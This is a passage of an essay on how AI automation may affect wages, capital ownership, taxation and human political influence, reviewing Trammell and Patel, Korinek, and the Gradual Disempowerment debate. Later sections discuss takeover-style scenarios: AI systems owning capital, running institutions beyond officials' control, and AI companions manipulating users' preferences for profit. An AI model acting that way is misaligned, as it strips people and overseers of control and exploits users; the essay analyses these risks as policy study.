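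These mistakes can be expensive. Blocking a machine that saves $2 on a $100 job costs society at most $2 per job, but delaying one that saves $70 costs up to $70 per job for each year of delay. Automation can also protect jobs from foreign rivals. Katz cites French research by Aghion and colleagues, who found that automation raised employment in industries exposed to international competition but not in others.

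Two US think tanks make a more general case against taxing machines. ITIF (2020) argues that higher taxes on machinery would significantly slow wage growth, which fits Caselli and Manning's finding that wages rise when investment goods get cheaper. The Tax Foundation objects that critics of self-checkout ignore what cashiers can produce in other jobs. Both points are strong as long as there is other work that people do better than machines.

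Governments can help workers directly without having to judge particular technologies. Katz prefers wage subsidies and training for those most at risk. Wage insurance, which tops up the pay of people who have to take a worse job, would help displaced workers while they can't borrow and would keep up their spending. Taxing labour and capital more evenly doesn't require judging technologies either, and Acemoglu and colleagues agree that with the right rates, governments wouldn't need to tax the adoption of automation at all. But support has to reach people quickly, and Beraja and Zorzi's result suggests that even generous benefits may leave some reason to slow automation.

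Taxes and delays have the most effect when AI is only slightly cheaper than a worker. If AI can do a $100 job for $5, an automation tax of 10% won't save the job, and neither will equal tax rates on labour and capital. Keeping a person in the job would also waste up to $95. The employer could pay the displaced worker $80 to stay at home and still be $15 better off, but competition gives it no reason to do so.

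## Whether owning capital can replace earning wages

If the displaced worker owned enough of her employer's shares, part of the saving from automation would reach her as dividends. This is the hope behind proposals to make everyone an investor. When income shifts from work to capital, people can share in that income only by owning capital or receiving transfers, so it matters a great deal who owns capital now.

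### Who owns shares and homes in the United States

American households had a record 33% of their wealth in shares at the end of 2025, compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026). A small minority owns most of these shares. The richest 1% of households held $28.3 trillion in the third quarter of 2025, according to the Federal Reserve's *Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held by the Top 1%*, and the next 9% held $20.9 trillion, according to a companion series. The news site Waya Media puts the top tenth's holding at more than 87% of the total, which implies that the top 1% own about half. The poorer half of households held 1.1% in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares*.

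If AI raised American households' dividends by $1 trillion a year and the money went to today's shareholders in proportion to their holdings, the average household in the poorer half would get about $165 a year, and the average household in the top 1% would get about $375,000.

These figures leave out shares in workplace pension plans, which the Federal Reserve counts separately. Pension plans spread ownership more widely, but people build them up from wages. A 55-year-old with $400,000 in a retirement plan has something to live on if she loses her job to AI, but a 25-year-old who never finds a first job has no wages to save.

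Middle-class wealth is mostly in homes. Households between the median and the top tenth held 45.9% of real estate in early 2025, according to FRED Trends' *Share of Real Estate Held by the 50th to 90th Wealth Percentiles*, but only about 12% of stocks. The lowest-earning 40% of Americans own just 12.9% of housing wealth, about as much as the top 1% of earners (Redfin, 2026). A home saves its owner from paying rent, but it doesn't entitle them to any of a data centre's profits. Philip Trammell and Dwarkesh Patel argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that an ordinary house near Kansas City is almost uniquely ill-suited to benefit from automation, because nobody needs it to make chips, robots or energy. They add that about a quarter of Americans have no net wealth.

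Private companies are a further obstacle, because ordinary savers can't buy their shares on a stock exchange. Trammell and Patel calculate that such companies held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and 19% in 2025. They expect the figure to keep rising, because outsiders find it hard to value a company whose main asset is secret technology. The 19% covers all industries, so it doesn't measure how much of AI's value is in private companies. A saver with an index fund still owns some of that value through listed chip makers and companies such as Microsoft, which has a stake in OpenAI, but misses the years when a new company grows fastest.

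### Trammell and Patel's argument

Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Patel, a podcaster, published their essay in December 2025. They start from the French economist Thomas Piketty's argument, in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013), that inequality tends to grow without limit because rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past but is probably right about a fully automated future.

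In a workshop with ten carpenters, the tenth hammer is worth much more than the thirtieth. As rich people buy more hammers, each hammer earns less, while the carpenters' work becomes more valuable because they are better equipped. In the earlier example, where capital grows tenfold and the elasticity of substitution is 0.5, the owners' total income falls by about three quarters. Saving by the rich therefore used to limit their own share of income and raise wages. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates as evidence that, in the United States at least, capital has not substituted for labour well enough to break this pattern.

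A robot that can do carpentry doesn't need a carpenter to work with it, so the thirtieth robot can be nearly as useful as the tenth, and owners can keep adding robots without driving down the return much. If the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor is 2, tenfold growth in capital raises the owners' income almost sixfold. Trammell and Patel's argument requires a good machine-made alternative to everything people produce, and enough capital to supply it, but it doesn't require every job to disappear. Wages could even be high, but they would be a shrinking share of total income.

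Income would then be about as unequal as the ownership of capital. The Gini coefficient, a common measure of inequality, is 0 if everyone has the same amount and 1 if one person has everything. Trammell and Patel put it at 0.42 for US incomes, 0.75 for wealth and well over 0.9 for shares in public companies. The highest on record for any country's incomes is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

Differences in saving would widen the gap further. Take two families that each own $1 million and earn 10% a year. One reinvests 90% of the return, so its fortune grows by 9% a year, while the other reinvests half and grows by 5%. After 30 years they have $13.3 million and $4.3 million, so the first is about three times as rich. After a century it is 42 times as rich. If the first family also earned 12% because it had access to better investments, it would be five times as rich after 30 years.

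However, these two families' living standards differ less than their wealth does. In the first year the patient family spends $10,000 and the other spends $50,000, and the patient family doesn't spend more than the other until year 44. Both are far better off than a neighbour with neither capital nor wages.

Some of the forces that used to break up fortunes would also weaken. Today a founder without inherited money can get rich by building a company, but if AIs start the companies, the profits go to whoever owns the AIs. Poor countries have caught up by importing machines and hiring cheap labour to run them, which stops working if the machines can run without workers. Trammell and Patel conclude that a steeply progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop inequality from becoming extreme.

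They want the tax to be global because capital can move. An investor can shift her capital abroad without shipping a factory, by building her next one there. Suppose she owns the same amount of capital in two countries, one of them raises its tax, and she invests all her earnings in the other. At a return of 5%, she has twice as much capital in the low-tax country as in the other after about eight years. At 100%, which might be possible if robots can build more robots, this takes about seven months.

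### Whether labour's share would fall to zero

The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that capital's share of income could rise a lot, but he thinks Trammell and Patel are too quick to conclude that labour's share would fall to zero. That could happen if machines were perfect substitutes for people. Albrecht claims that labour would then be worthless however much capital there was, but in Restrepo's model wages hold steady while their share of income shrinks.

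When machines are good but imperfect substitutes for workers, labour's share of income approaches zero only if capital grows without limit. Investors will keep adding machines only while the return covers depreciation plus what savers require for waiting, which Albrecht puts at 3% to 5% a year. The table shows how much labour's share depends on this minimum return. It uses the earlier production function with an elasticity of 2, in an economy where capital starts out receiving 40% of income and earning 40% a year before depreciation.

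| Return that investors need before depreciation | Capital stops growing at | Capital's share of income |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 2 times its starting level | 48% |
| 20% | 36 times its starting level | 80% |
| 13% | No limit | Approaches 100% |

In this economy, an additional machine earns at least 16% no matter how many there already are, so investors who need only 13% keep adding them. Albrecht suggests that investors in AI hardware could need 33%, because chips may lose 30% of their value a year as better ones come out, and savers want another 3%. Fast progress in AI would then make machines better substitutes for people but also raise the return that investors need from them.

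But obsolescence holds back investment less than wear does. Suppose a $100 chip loses 30% of its value because an equally fast one now costs $70. The old chip had to earn $33 a year, but the new one has to earn only 33% of $70, or $23. As long as chips keep getting cheaper, investors can add more computing power even if each addition is less useful than the last.

Albrecht's distinction between a high capital share and a complete one matters for workers. In the table's middle row, labour's share falls from 60% to 20%, but wages triple, provided that machines don't also take over new tasks. People without capital would be much better off in that case than if nobody needed their work.

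### Whether people would still need to own anything

Technology analyst Ben Thompson argues in Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition* that if AI can do everything, everyone can have everything, so it may not matter who owns the robots. But plentiful output doesn't reach people who have nothing to trade for it, like the hypothetical Ben in the earlier example of an economy that Ada owns.

Thompson's argument about work is better. In 1810, 81% of Americans worked in agriculture, and two centuries later about 1% did, because people moved into jobs that nobody in 1810 could have imagined. He expects people to keep moving into new jobs even if AI is better at every existing one, because people want things made or done by other people. He thinks that cheap AI art will make human art more valuable, and that people will want to hear a podcast host partly because the host is human. He also finds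 Trammell and Patel inconsistent because they expect people in a world of abundance to care about having less than others, but don't allow for how much people might value each other's work.

He is probably right that this demand will survive, but it may not give many people an income. A podcast can reach ten million listeners for little more than it costs to reach ten thousand, so a few popular hosts can meet much of the demand. Care, teaching and live performance would employ more people, as long as the owners of capital kept spending enough on them.

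Thompson also finds it implausible that AI could become so capable while people still controlled it under the property laws of 2025. In *Dos Capital*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz expands this objection into a list of unstated premises. The economy must keep supporting human life. People must remain the main owners of capital and be able to manage it sensibly among much more capable minds. Property rights must hold even for someone who claims a galaxy, yet a government must be able to tax that person heavily.

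Zvi agrees that these premises lead to extreme inequality by simple arithmetic. But he points out that Trammell and Patel discuss charitable trusts as future owners of capital and ignore AIs. If AIs could own property, they would be the most patient and skilful investors, and by the essay's own logic they would end up with nearly everything. The patient family's share of wealth in the example would then shrink too. This is a serious objection to any plan that relies only on handing out shares, though how serious depends on whether AIs could acquire property and whether people could keep theirs.

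Zvi doesn't think inequality is bad in itself. He would gladly have a thousand times his present wealth while others owned galaxies, though he accepts that great wealth can turn into political power. He still thinks markets alone would not be enough, because people with neither wages nor capital would starve unless someone gave them money. He expects the economy to be so rich that a very small tax could support everyone.

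### The insurance that nobody could buy

Markets could in principle compensate people who lose income because of AI, without taxes. For example, two people might not yet know which of them will become an inventor and which a worker. Without AI, each would earn $50,000. With AI, the inventor would earn $200,000 and the worker $20,000. If each has an even chance of either role, both would gladly agree in advance to split the total equally, which guarantees each $110,000. They would have to agree before learning their roles, because afterward the inventor would have no reason to sign.

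Korinek and Stiglitz (2017) generalise this example in *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment*. If everyone could buy perfect insurance before knowing their place in the economy, new technology would always make everybody better off, because the winners would owe the losers compensation. Such insurance is the first welfare theorem's condition of complete markets, applied to the risk of being born into a position that new technology harms.

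Several things prevent such insurance. People can't write a contract about a technology that nobody has thought of. By the time AI was understood clearly enough to put in a contract, there was already some chance that it would replace workers, so paying the premium would itself have been a loss. The natural sellers would be future inventors and investors, who know more about AI than the workers buying the insurance. An inventor who had promised away all the gains would also have little reason to invent.

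Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that taxing the winners and paying the losers brings an economy closer to the outcome ideal markets would have produced. This is a good reply to the claim that all redistribution interferes with efficient markets. It doesn't settle how much the winners should pay, because nobody signed an insurance contract, and even ideal insurance would leave inventors with some reward. But that reward may not need to be enormous. Korinek and Stiglitz doubt that Bill Gates would have worked much less if he had known that the government would take half of his returns above $10 billion.

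Owners cannot always compensate workers for their losses, because redistribution wastes money. Suppose an invention brings owners $100 and costs workers $40. If owners must give up $1.50 for each dollar that reaches workers, full compensation costs $60 and everyone can gain. If they must give up $3, it costs $120, which is more than they gained, so no transfer can leave both groups better off. Whether workers have good reason to welcome AI or oppose it therefore depends partly on how much redistribution wastes.

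### What taxes cost in growth

Albrecht argues that a tax on capital would be especially wasteful while workers still earn wages. Suppose savers insist on earning 5% a year after tax, and machines lose 5% of their value each year. The economy has $400 of capital and produces $100 a year, of which workers get $60. If the government takes half of the return on capital, a machine has to earn 10% before tax, on top of its loss in value, to be worth owning. People then invest less until capital has fallen by about half.

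In a standard model where labour's share stays at 60%, output then settles at $76 and wages at $46. The tax raises $10, so even if workers receive all of it, they end up with $56 instead of $60. Making the tax global would stop owners from moving their capital abroad, but they could still avoid the tax by spending their money instead of saving it. The tax shrinks the capital stock more when machines can replace workers more easily.

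The example assumes that savers will supply any amount of capital at a 5% return and none below it. If they would save nearly as much for a lower return, owners would bear more of the tax and workers could gain. Albrecht's objection also weakens as wages disappear, because the tax can't reduce the wages of people who earn none. The objection would then rest on the tax's effect on growth.

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood (2026) would rely mainly on a consumption tax once AI has replaced most labour. In a simple example, an economy has $1,000 of capital that earns 10%, or $100, a year. Its owners spend 2% of their wealth, or $20, and reinvest the other $80, so the economy grows by 8%. The government wants to raise $10 in the first year for people without capital, who will spend all of it.

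| | No tax | 100% sales tax | 10% tax on capital income |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goods that owners consume | $20 | $10 | $20 |
| Goods that other people consume | $0 | $10 | $10 |
| Reinvested | $80 | $80 | $70 |
| Growth | 8% | 8% | 7% |
| Size after 30 years | 10.1 times | 10.1 times | 7.6 times |

The sales tax and the tax on capital income raise the same amount at first, but the tax on capital income leaves the economy 24% smaller after 30 years. The sales tax doesn't discourage saving, because it doesn't change the reward for waiting to spend. With the sales tax in place, savings that grow from $100 to $200 still buy twice as many goods. The tax on capital income reduces that reward by taking part of the $100 gain.

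Korinek and Lockwood prove that a constant consumption tax has the same effect as a tax on wages combined with a one-off levy on existing wealth. A consumption tax that adds a fraction t to prices reduces what people can buy by t/(1 + t), so a 100% tax halves it. Economists often object to a direct levy on wealth because owners would fear that the government might repeat it. A surprise rise in the consumption tax is the same kind of levy, and it also hurts pensioners who had expected to spend their savings at the old prices.

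A high sales tax would also give people good reason to buy goods on the black market or do more for themselves at home. Korinek and Lockwood roughly estimate that the United States could replace all its present taxes with a sales tax of about 37.5%. A government that needed much more revenue than this would have to tax some goods more heavily than others, or fall back on taxing capital despite the drawbacks.

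Trammell and Patel added a note in January 2026 accepting that a flat consumption tax is efficient in a simple model of a fully automated economy. They still prefer a progressive tax on capital, because a flat tax on spending doesn't stop ownership from becoming concentrated, and owners have power even if they live modestly. Rich people could also delay spending until a friendlier government cuts the rate. The choice between the two taxes depends partly on whether the aim is to give everyone enough to live on or to prevent a few people from owning almost everything.

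A consumption tax fails if hardly anyone with wealth consumes. Korinek and Lockwood consider a later stage in which AIs control the capital and use it for their own purposes, so little of their output reaches people in a form that a sales tax could cover. They compare the problem to harvesting a forest, where cutting more now leaves less to grow. In their simplest model, the government should take a share of the AIs' capital each year equal to the rate at which people discount the future, about 4%. With this tax, capital that would otherwise grow by 20% a year would grow by about 15%, and after 30 years there would be 71% less of it.

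The 4% figure depends on how much people mind having less now and more later. Under another standard assumption about that preference, the best rate is about 11% and growth falls to 7%. All of this assumes that people can still make the AIs pay.

Taxes on land and monopoly profits can in theory raise money without slowing growth, because taxing land doesn't reduce the amount of it. But Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources account for only about 5% of world income, excluding the value of urban land. Monopoly profits may be larger in AI, though they are hard to distinguish from a reward for taking risks. If ten developers invest $10 billion each, nine lose everything, and one gets back $120 billion, investors as a group make only 20%, even though the winner's profit looks hugely excessive. If the government took half of the winner's gain and gave the losers nothing, the group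 would get back $65 billion on the $100 billion it invested, and few people would fund the next attempt.

Popular proposals to tax AI directly need the same care. Korinek and Lockwood would tax the tokens or robot services that households buy, but not those that businesses use in production. A general tax on compute or robots would discourage investment. As long as people remain the main consumers, Korinek and Lockwood would use such a tax only if consumption taxes had reached their limits.

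### Shares for everyone, public funds and basic income

A government could also own part of the capital itself. Countries with oil, such as Norway, already invest public money in shares through sovereign wealth funds. In the example economy with $1,000 of capital, a fund could pay out 2% of its value each year and still grow as fast as everyone else's wealth. It would have to own half of all capital to pay $10 in the first year at that rate. The 100% sales tax in effect takes the same half. A fund with only $100 could also pay $10 a year by giving away its whole return, but it would never grow, and after 30 years it would own about 1% of all capital.

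How much the fund slows growth depends on how the government acquires its shares. If it buys them with money from a consumption tax and reinvests as much as private owners would, growth need not slow. If it confiscates them, investors may expect it to do so again and put less money into new companies. Political control is another risk, since a minister might direct the fund's money to a failing company in an important district.

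Giving shares to individuals, which Korinek and Lockwood call Universal Basic Capital, avoids some of this political control. But a person who sells $10,000 of shares to pay a hospital bill loses the income from them, and without wages they can't save up again. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest that society might need a maximum rate of spending, which would protect people from permanent poverty but take away some control over their own money. They suggest it might also need a minimum rate, to stop the fortunes of the most patient savers from outgrowing all others. Trammell and Patel also propose making it easier for companies to list their shares and for banks to invest small savings in faster-growing firms. These last two measures should not slow growth much, but they don't help people who have nothing to invest.

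AI companies have begun to support such schemes. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* proposes letting existing US capital accounts, which can hold only index funds, buy stakes in AI companies. It supports this even with unemployment at about 5%, and mentions basic income, public wealth funds and equity sharing as options if unemployment reaches unprecedented levels. AI companies would also benefit from new buyers for their shares. A household with its savings in a few of these companies takes much more risk than one with an index fund.

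A basic income is a regular payment to everyone, with no conditions. It reaches people who own nothing, and a recipient can't lose it through one bad decision. In the United States, $1,000 a month for every adult would cost about $3.2 trillion a year, or roughly a tenth of GDP. In an economy ten times as large, the same payment would cost about 1% of GDP. The payment may lead some people to work less, but that matters less as their work becomes less valuable. Most of the slowdown in growth comes from the tax that funds the payment, so taxing consumption slows growth less than taxing capital. Unlike someone who owns shares, though, a recipient depends on a government's willingness to keep paying.

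Owning shares before AI arrives also provides some of the insurance that Korinek and Stiglitz find missing, because shares in AI companies would probably pay most if wages fall. But few workers could afford enough shares. A paralegal who fears that AI will cut her pay by $25,000 a year would need $250,000 of shares beforehand to cover the loss, assuming that AI tripled their value and she could safely spend 5% of the gain each year. A public fund could buy shares on behalf of people like her, but if it waited until wages had fallen, it would have to pay three times as much for them.

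## Whether an economy that does not need workers would still serve people

Adam Smith pointed out in 1776 that people can expect their dinner because the butcher and the baker look after their own interests. A butcher sells beef to a carpenter because he wants the carpenter's money, which the carpenter earned by making things for other people. If nobody wants the carpenter's work any more and he owns nothing, the butcher has no selfish reason to feed him.

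*The benevolence of the butcher*, a 2023 essay, describes an economy with AGI in which 10,000 people own all the AI systems and robots. They could trade the output among themselves and leave everyone else out. The essay criticises a proposal by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, to pay everyone an income from a tax on capital, because it relies on the owners' generosity. But a tax doesn't depend on generosity if a government can make the owners pay. It is harder to explain why a government would keep making them pay once it no longer needed its citizens' work either.

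### How people could lose influence gradually

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., January 2025) argues that people could lose control of the economy, culture and the state even if no AI tried to take it. Most stories about an AI catastrophe involve a sudden seizure of power by AI systems. In the paper's scenario, companies and governments would replace people with AI wherever it worked better, and each replacement would remove a little human influence.

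People now steer the economy by working, spending and owning things. A chemical company that wants to dump waste in a river needs engineers and drivers, and one of them might refuse or call a journalist. Customers can stop buying, and shareholders can replace the managers. AI weakens all these checks. The company no longer needs the drivers, people without wages buy too little for a boycott to have much effect, and shareholders can't easily supervise decisions that AI systems make too fast to follow.

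People can have influence without protesting. A city that needs nurses has to have homes they can afford, and a company that needs programmers benefits from good schools. Kulveit and colleagues think that economies and governments serve people partly because they can't function without them. If AI replaced workers, people could lose this protection without anyone deciding to abolish it.

People could lose influence while getting richer. If the economy grows twentyfold and people's share of all income falls from 100% to 10%, they have twice as much to spend. Kulveit and colleagues distinguish this relative loss from an absolute one, in which people can no longer get what they need. Competition for land and energy could turn the first into the second. If the amount of land is fixed, and companies and AI systems spend the same fraction of their budgets on it as people do, people end up with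 10% of the land. A tiny share of an astronomically large economy might therefore buy plenty of software but very little food. The ecologist Salvador Pueyo makes a similar point in *Growth, degrowth, and the challenge of artificial superintelligence* (2018), responding to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's suggestion that even such a share would be a fortune.

Kulveit and colleagues also argue that people's economic and political losses reinforce each other. If AI companies pay most of the taxes, a government may let them build data centres on farmland despite local protests. Food would then cost more, leaving the protesters with less money to fight the next decision.

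How far such a spiral goes depends on its strength. Suppose people lose 10% of their economic influence, and each loss of influence in the economy or in politics causes a loss half as large in the other. The economic loss grows from 10% to 12.5%, then to 13.1%, and levels off at about 13.3%. If each loss causes another of the same size, the spiral never stops. A permanent loss of control therefore requires either a very strong spiral or a very large initial loss. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a detailed critique, also disputes the direction of the effect, arguing that people who start out with most of the wealth could use it to keep their influence over culture and the state.

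### The comparison with oil states

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, make a similar argument about what governments gain by investing in people. If a child's schooling costs the state $100,000 and raises her lifetime earnings by $500,000, the state gets back $150,000 at a tax rate of 30%. If AI does most work and schooling raises her earnings by only $50,000, the state gets back $15,000, a loss of $85,000. Parents might still want human teachers, but Drago and Laine worry that nobody with money would have a reason to pay them.

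Drago and Laine compare an economy that doesn't need workers to the resource curse, the tendency of countries rich in oil or minerals to grow more slowly and have more poverty than countries with more varied economies. A ruler who gets his money from an oil field doesn't need a productive population to tax. Corporate taxes provided 11.5% of government revenue in the average OECD country in 2022, while oil provides about 30% in Norway and 75% in Saudi Arabia. Drago and Laine would take a similar dependence on taxes from AI companies as a sign that the curse had begun.

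One of their examples is the Democratic Republic of the Congo, where an estimated 73.5% of people lived on less than $2.15 a day in 2024, although the country has unmined minerals worth more than $24 trillion. This is weak evidence, because a ruler earns nothing from minerals until they are mined, and the country has also suffered decades of war and upheaval.

Drago and Laine take a better comparison from the political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog. Between 1995 and 2014, Oman and Equatorial Guinea both had just over $8,000 of resource income per person, and each had kept the same autocratic ruler since the 1970s. Child mortality in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while infant mortality in Equatorial Guinea fell only from 263 to 109, and most people there remained extremely poor. *Position: Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (2026) also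 uses the oil analogy, but claims that most citizens of Oman and Saudi Arabia live in abject poverty, which is hard to reconcile with Oman's record.

Eibl and Hertog argue that rulers of oil states mainly want to stay in power, and build welfare states when they fear a revolt. Norway shows that democracy can also lead a state to share its oil wealth. Its oil fund holds more than $300,000 per citizen, but the country had a stable democracy and an honest civil service long before it found oil. Drago and Laine cite research by Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but those with fairly strong democracies did not.

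Oil income thus lets a government neglect its people, and whether it does depends heavily on the institutions it already has. This is fairly good news for established democracies. But oil states still need people to run their armies and offices, and they have to prepare for the oil to run out. Drago and Laine expect AI to remove both constraints. However, supporting people would take a much smaller share of income in a much larger economy, so even a government with little reason to care might pay.

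### Strikes, revolts and votes

*The benevolence of the butcher* argues that people who don't control AI would have no way to put pressure on those who do. A strike is useless if nobody wants the strikers' labour, and robot soldiers won't change sides out of sympathy. Drago and Laine add that AI could help a government spot nearly every serious threat to its power. They think fear of revolt improved life in Oman, and that fear might then disappear.

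*AI Behavioral Science* (2025) describes a formal model in which a government can redistribute income, regulate automation or repress its people. In it, automation and repression are complements, so more of one makes the other more attractive. For example, suppose automation would bring a ruling group $100, but displaced workers would revolt unless the rulers either shared $60 with them or spent $70 on soldiers. The rulers would share and keep $40. If AI cuts the cost of repression to $20, they would use force instead and keep $80. Automation is then twice as profitable for them, so they have reason to speed it up. If this displaces more workers, sharing gets more expensive and force becomes even more attractive.

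In a democracy, people can protect their interests without threatening anyone. *How to Count AIs* (2026), which proposes a kind of corporation for AI agents, responds to the fear of disempowerment by pointing out that people will still be able to vote and regulate AI. Pensioners are a good example of what voting can achieve. They produce little that a government can tax, but most of them live fairly well in rich democracies.

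But pensioners share a country with workers who pay taxes and expect to grow old themselves. Pensioners are also more vulnerable than workers when politics goes wrong. One of Kulveit's co-authors points out in the comments on *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* that a worker who loses her savings can live on her wages, while a pensioner who loses her pension may starve. If nobody can earn a wage, everyone is as vulnerable as the pensioner.

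*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes a more direct threat to voters, in which robots become legal persons, promise to give their earnings to charity, and eventually outnumber human voters. People could refuse to give robots the vote, so it seems more likely that elections would continue but have less effect on what governments do. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them, and even what the existing law is. Ministers could then sign bills they barely understand, and voting them out might change little.

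The token-tax paper recommends taxing AI before governments lose their reasons to care about citizens. The timing makes sense because people need to use their bargaining power before they lose it. But the tax would make the state more dependent on AI companies for revenue, much as some governments depend on oil. The tax would protect people better if a law that is hard to repeal sent the revenue directly to them.

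### Whether companies need human customers

Companies sell to each other as well as to the public. A mine buys robots, the robot factory buys steel, and the steelworks buys ore from the mine. This weakens the common argument that the owners of AI would have to keep the public supplied with money because companies can't sell to people who have none. In the table, people initially spend $70 a year and companies invest $30. Each year after that, people's spending falls by 5% and investment grows by 15%.

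| Year | People's spending | Companies' investment | Total | People's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $70 | $30 | $100 | 70% |
| 10 | $42 | $121 | $163 | 26% |
| 20 | $25 | $491 | $516 | 5% |

In an economy that does not need workers, total output could grow every year even as the public buys less. A rich owner who wants a colony on Mars, or a state that wants a larger army, can keep factories busy without selling anything to the public. Rapid layoffs could still cause a recession during the transition.

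Pueyo argues that such an economy could even grow without anybody wanting the result. He starts with the money that companies have left to reinvest:

retained earnings = F − w·L − (i + δ)·K − g

Here F is the value of output, w the wage, L labour, K capital, i what owners receive on each unit of capital, δ the rate at which capital wears out, and g taxes. Wages, dividends and taxes all leave a company with less money for growth. Suppose two companies start at the same size and each earn 20% a year after wages, wear and taxes. One pays half of this to its shareholders and grows by 10% a year. The other reinvests everything and grows by 20%. After 30 years, the second is about 14 times as large as the first.

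Pueyo concludes that if governments didn't interfere, competition would favour companies that pay people, eventually including their owners, as little as possible. Companies would mostly build things for other companies to use, and the economy would serve no purpose. The drive to grow arises because companies that grow more slowly end up with a smaller share of the economy. He doesn't assume that programmers make a mistake with the AI's goals.

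Pueyo's argument is good on wages but weaker on owners. A shareholder can tell a company to reinvest everything for 30 years and then pay her, so fast growth doesn't mean she has lost control. His argument depends on companies without effective human owners, such as non-profits or companies that own each other. Someone has to set these up, and a government could forbid them.

### AI systems as consumers

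If AI systems came to own capital, as Kulveit suggests they might, their spending on their own goals would count as consumption too. A telescope maker would have the same reason to produce for an AI that wants to map distant galaxies as for a human astronomer. Total consumption could rise quickly while human consumption fell.

*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* questions why AI systems would own anything. Competition gives an owner reason to let her AI earn as much as possible, but not to let it keep the money. Even if AIs were paid wages, copies might compete until each earned just enough to pay for its own compute, leaving nothing to save.

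One commenter replied that, by the same reasoning, companies could never grow. Competition pushes profits down, but some companies still earn more than they spend and build a lasting lead. If an AI pays $2 an hour for compute and has loyal customers who pay $2.20, it can save 20 cents an hour and invest it. So a few AIs could become very rich even if the average AI's wages are low. They would still need permission to hold property, or people willing to hold it for them.

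The comments also raise a problem for Korinek and Lockwood's consumption tax. A holiday bought by a person is clearly consumption, but an AI that buys more compute may be investing in its business or pursuing a goal of its own, and a tax inspector may not be able to tell which. The tax would miss the purchase if the AI called it an investment.

### When AI can change what people want

Kulveit's comparison between adults and a five-year-old also bears on whether customers control what companies make. Parents shape a child's beliefs as well as her wants, so a child of religious parents usually believes in God. Because children are easy to influence and know less about the world, the law protects them from harmful influence such as grooming for sex, while still letting adults persuade them to like vegetables. Kulveit suggests that adults might need similar protection from far more capable AI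 systems.

Such laws would conflict with the usual case for markets, which treats people's choices as the best guide to what is good for them. Suppose a lonely man would pay at most $5 a month for an AI companion. The companion influences him until he is willing to pay $100, and the company charges him $60. By his new preferences he gains $40 a month, but by his old ones he loses $55. Calculating consumer surplus doesn't show which figure is right. If the companion really comforts him, his old preference may have been mistaken, but if he has become addicted, the $40 isn't a benefit.

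*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* offers some reasons for optimism. As long as people have most of the money, they decide which films, news and companions make a profit. People who use AI in ways that harm them will visibly do badly and lose status, and others will copy those who do well. Kulveit replies that culture doesn't follow money so closely, since people who earn almost nothing from running anonymous accounts can influence what a billionaire thinks. His co-author adds that people already produce clickbait for profit, and that shareholders of a company that makes it with AI would want even more.

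Another commenter compares this to the French court before the revolution, where aristocrats read Voltaire although he attacked their privileges. Few writers on their own side were as witty. AI might make it possible to produce very engaging work on a small budget, so people who want to keep human control could compete even if they paid for only 1% of what is published. This is plausible if readers can choose between the two sides' work, but it doesn't help much if companies find that flattery sells better than the truth and stop offering honest AI.

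### Whether the owners would lose control too

An AI is aligned with someone if it does what that person wants. Whether the owners of capital would keep control of their capital depends largely on alignment. An owner with an honest and obedient AI can tell it to invest her money, watch for threats to her interests and explain what is happening. But alignment does little for a person who owns nothing, because an AI that serves its owner perfectly will also help the owner keep everything. For that person, it matters more whether elections, courts and taxes still work.

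*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* makes this distinction its main objection. It accepts that most people could lose power to a small group of officials, executives and investors, but finds little reason to think this group would lose power too. Perhaps a few dozen people run the leading countries and AI companies. If honest AI advisers warned them that they were about to lose everything through competition, they would have very strong reasons to agree on limits. The paper estimates that everyone losing power even though alignment is solved is about ten times less likely than an extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

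Kulveit thinks this overstates how much control the people at the top have. British officials collect taxes in the name of the king, who once had great influence over taxes and now has almost none. In the same way, AI systems could run a company or a government in the name of people who only approve the results. A reader objects that British kings didn't lose their power peacefully. Charles I was executed and James II was deposed, and later kings gave up power partly because they knew this. If so, the example fits a violent AI takeover better than a gradual loss of control.

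Kulveit also asks whom a government's AI would obey. If it obeys the president personally, the republic has become a dictatorship. If it serves the state as an institution, it may keep acting regardless of what any official wants. The critique's reply is that officials would notice this and change the AI's instructions. Whether they could is partly a technical question about alignment and partly a legal question about who may give the AI orders.

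Another co-author describes how leaders might give up control even if AI does what they ask. A leader could accept a hundred years of wealth and power in exchange for letting AI take over afterwards. Rivals would then have to accept similar deals or fall behind. To prevent this by cooperating, leaders would have to agree on how to divide the gains. Companies that know how to build well-aligned AI might also use a less reliable kind because it works better or costs less.

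Marginal Revolution's *Gradual Empowerment?* (2025) makes an economist's case that people were never in control of their societies. A single person has almost no power against everyone else acting together, but is usually safe because others rarely unite. AI systems in China and America are also unlikely to cooperate against people, and cheap copies of leading models will probably spread ownership widely. The post therefore concludes that AI systems and their owners will probably keep each other in check.

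Cheap models do make a monopoly on AI less likely. But Kulveit and colleagues' argument doesn't depend on AI systems acting together. The carpenter at the start of this section goes hungry because each buyer separately finds a cheaper supplier. Rivalry between AI systems could even make this worse by pushing each owner to replace people faster.

Economists' formal models don't settle the question. In *Techno-Feudalism and the Rise of AGI* (2025), the shift of power to the owners of AGI depends mainly on how easily AGI replaces labour, which the modeller has to assume. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) compares how policies would affect inequality when AI is only a tool, when it automates some essential tasks, and when it automates all of them. The comparison is useful to a government that wants to redistribute, but Drago and Laine doubt that a government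 would want to do so.

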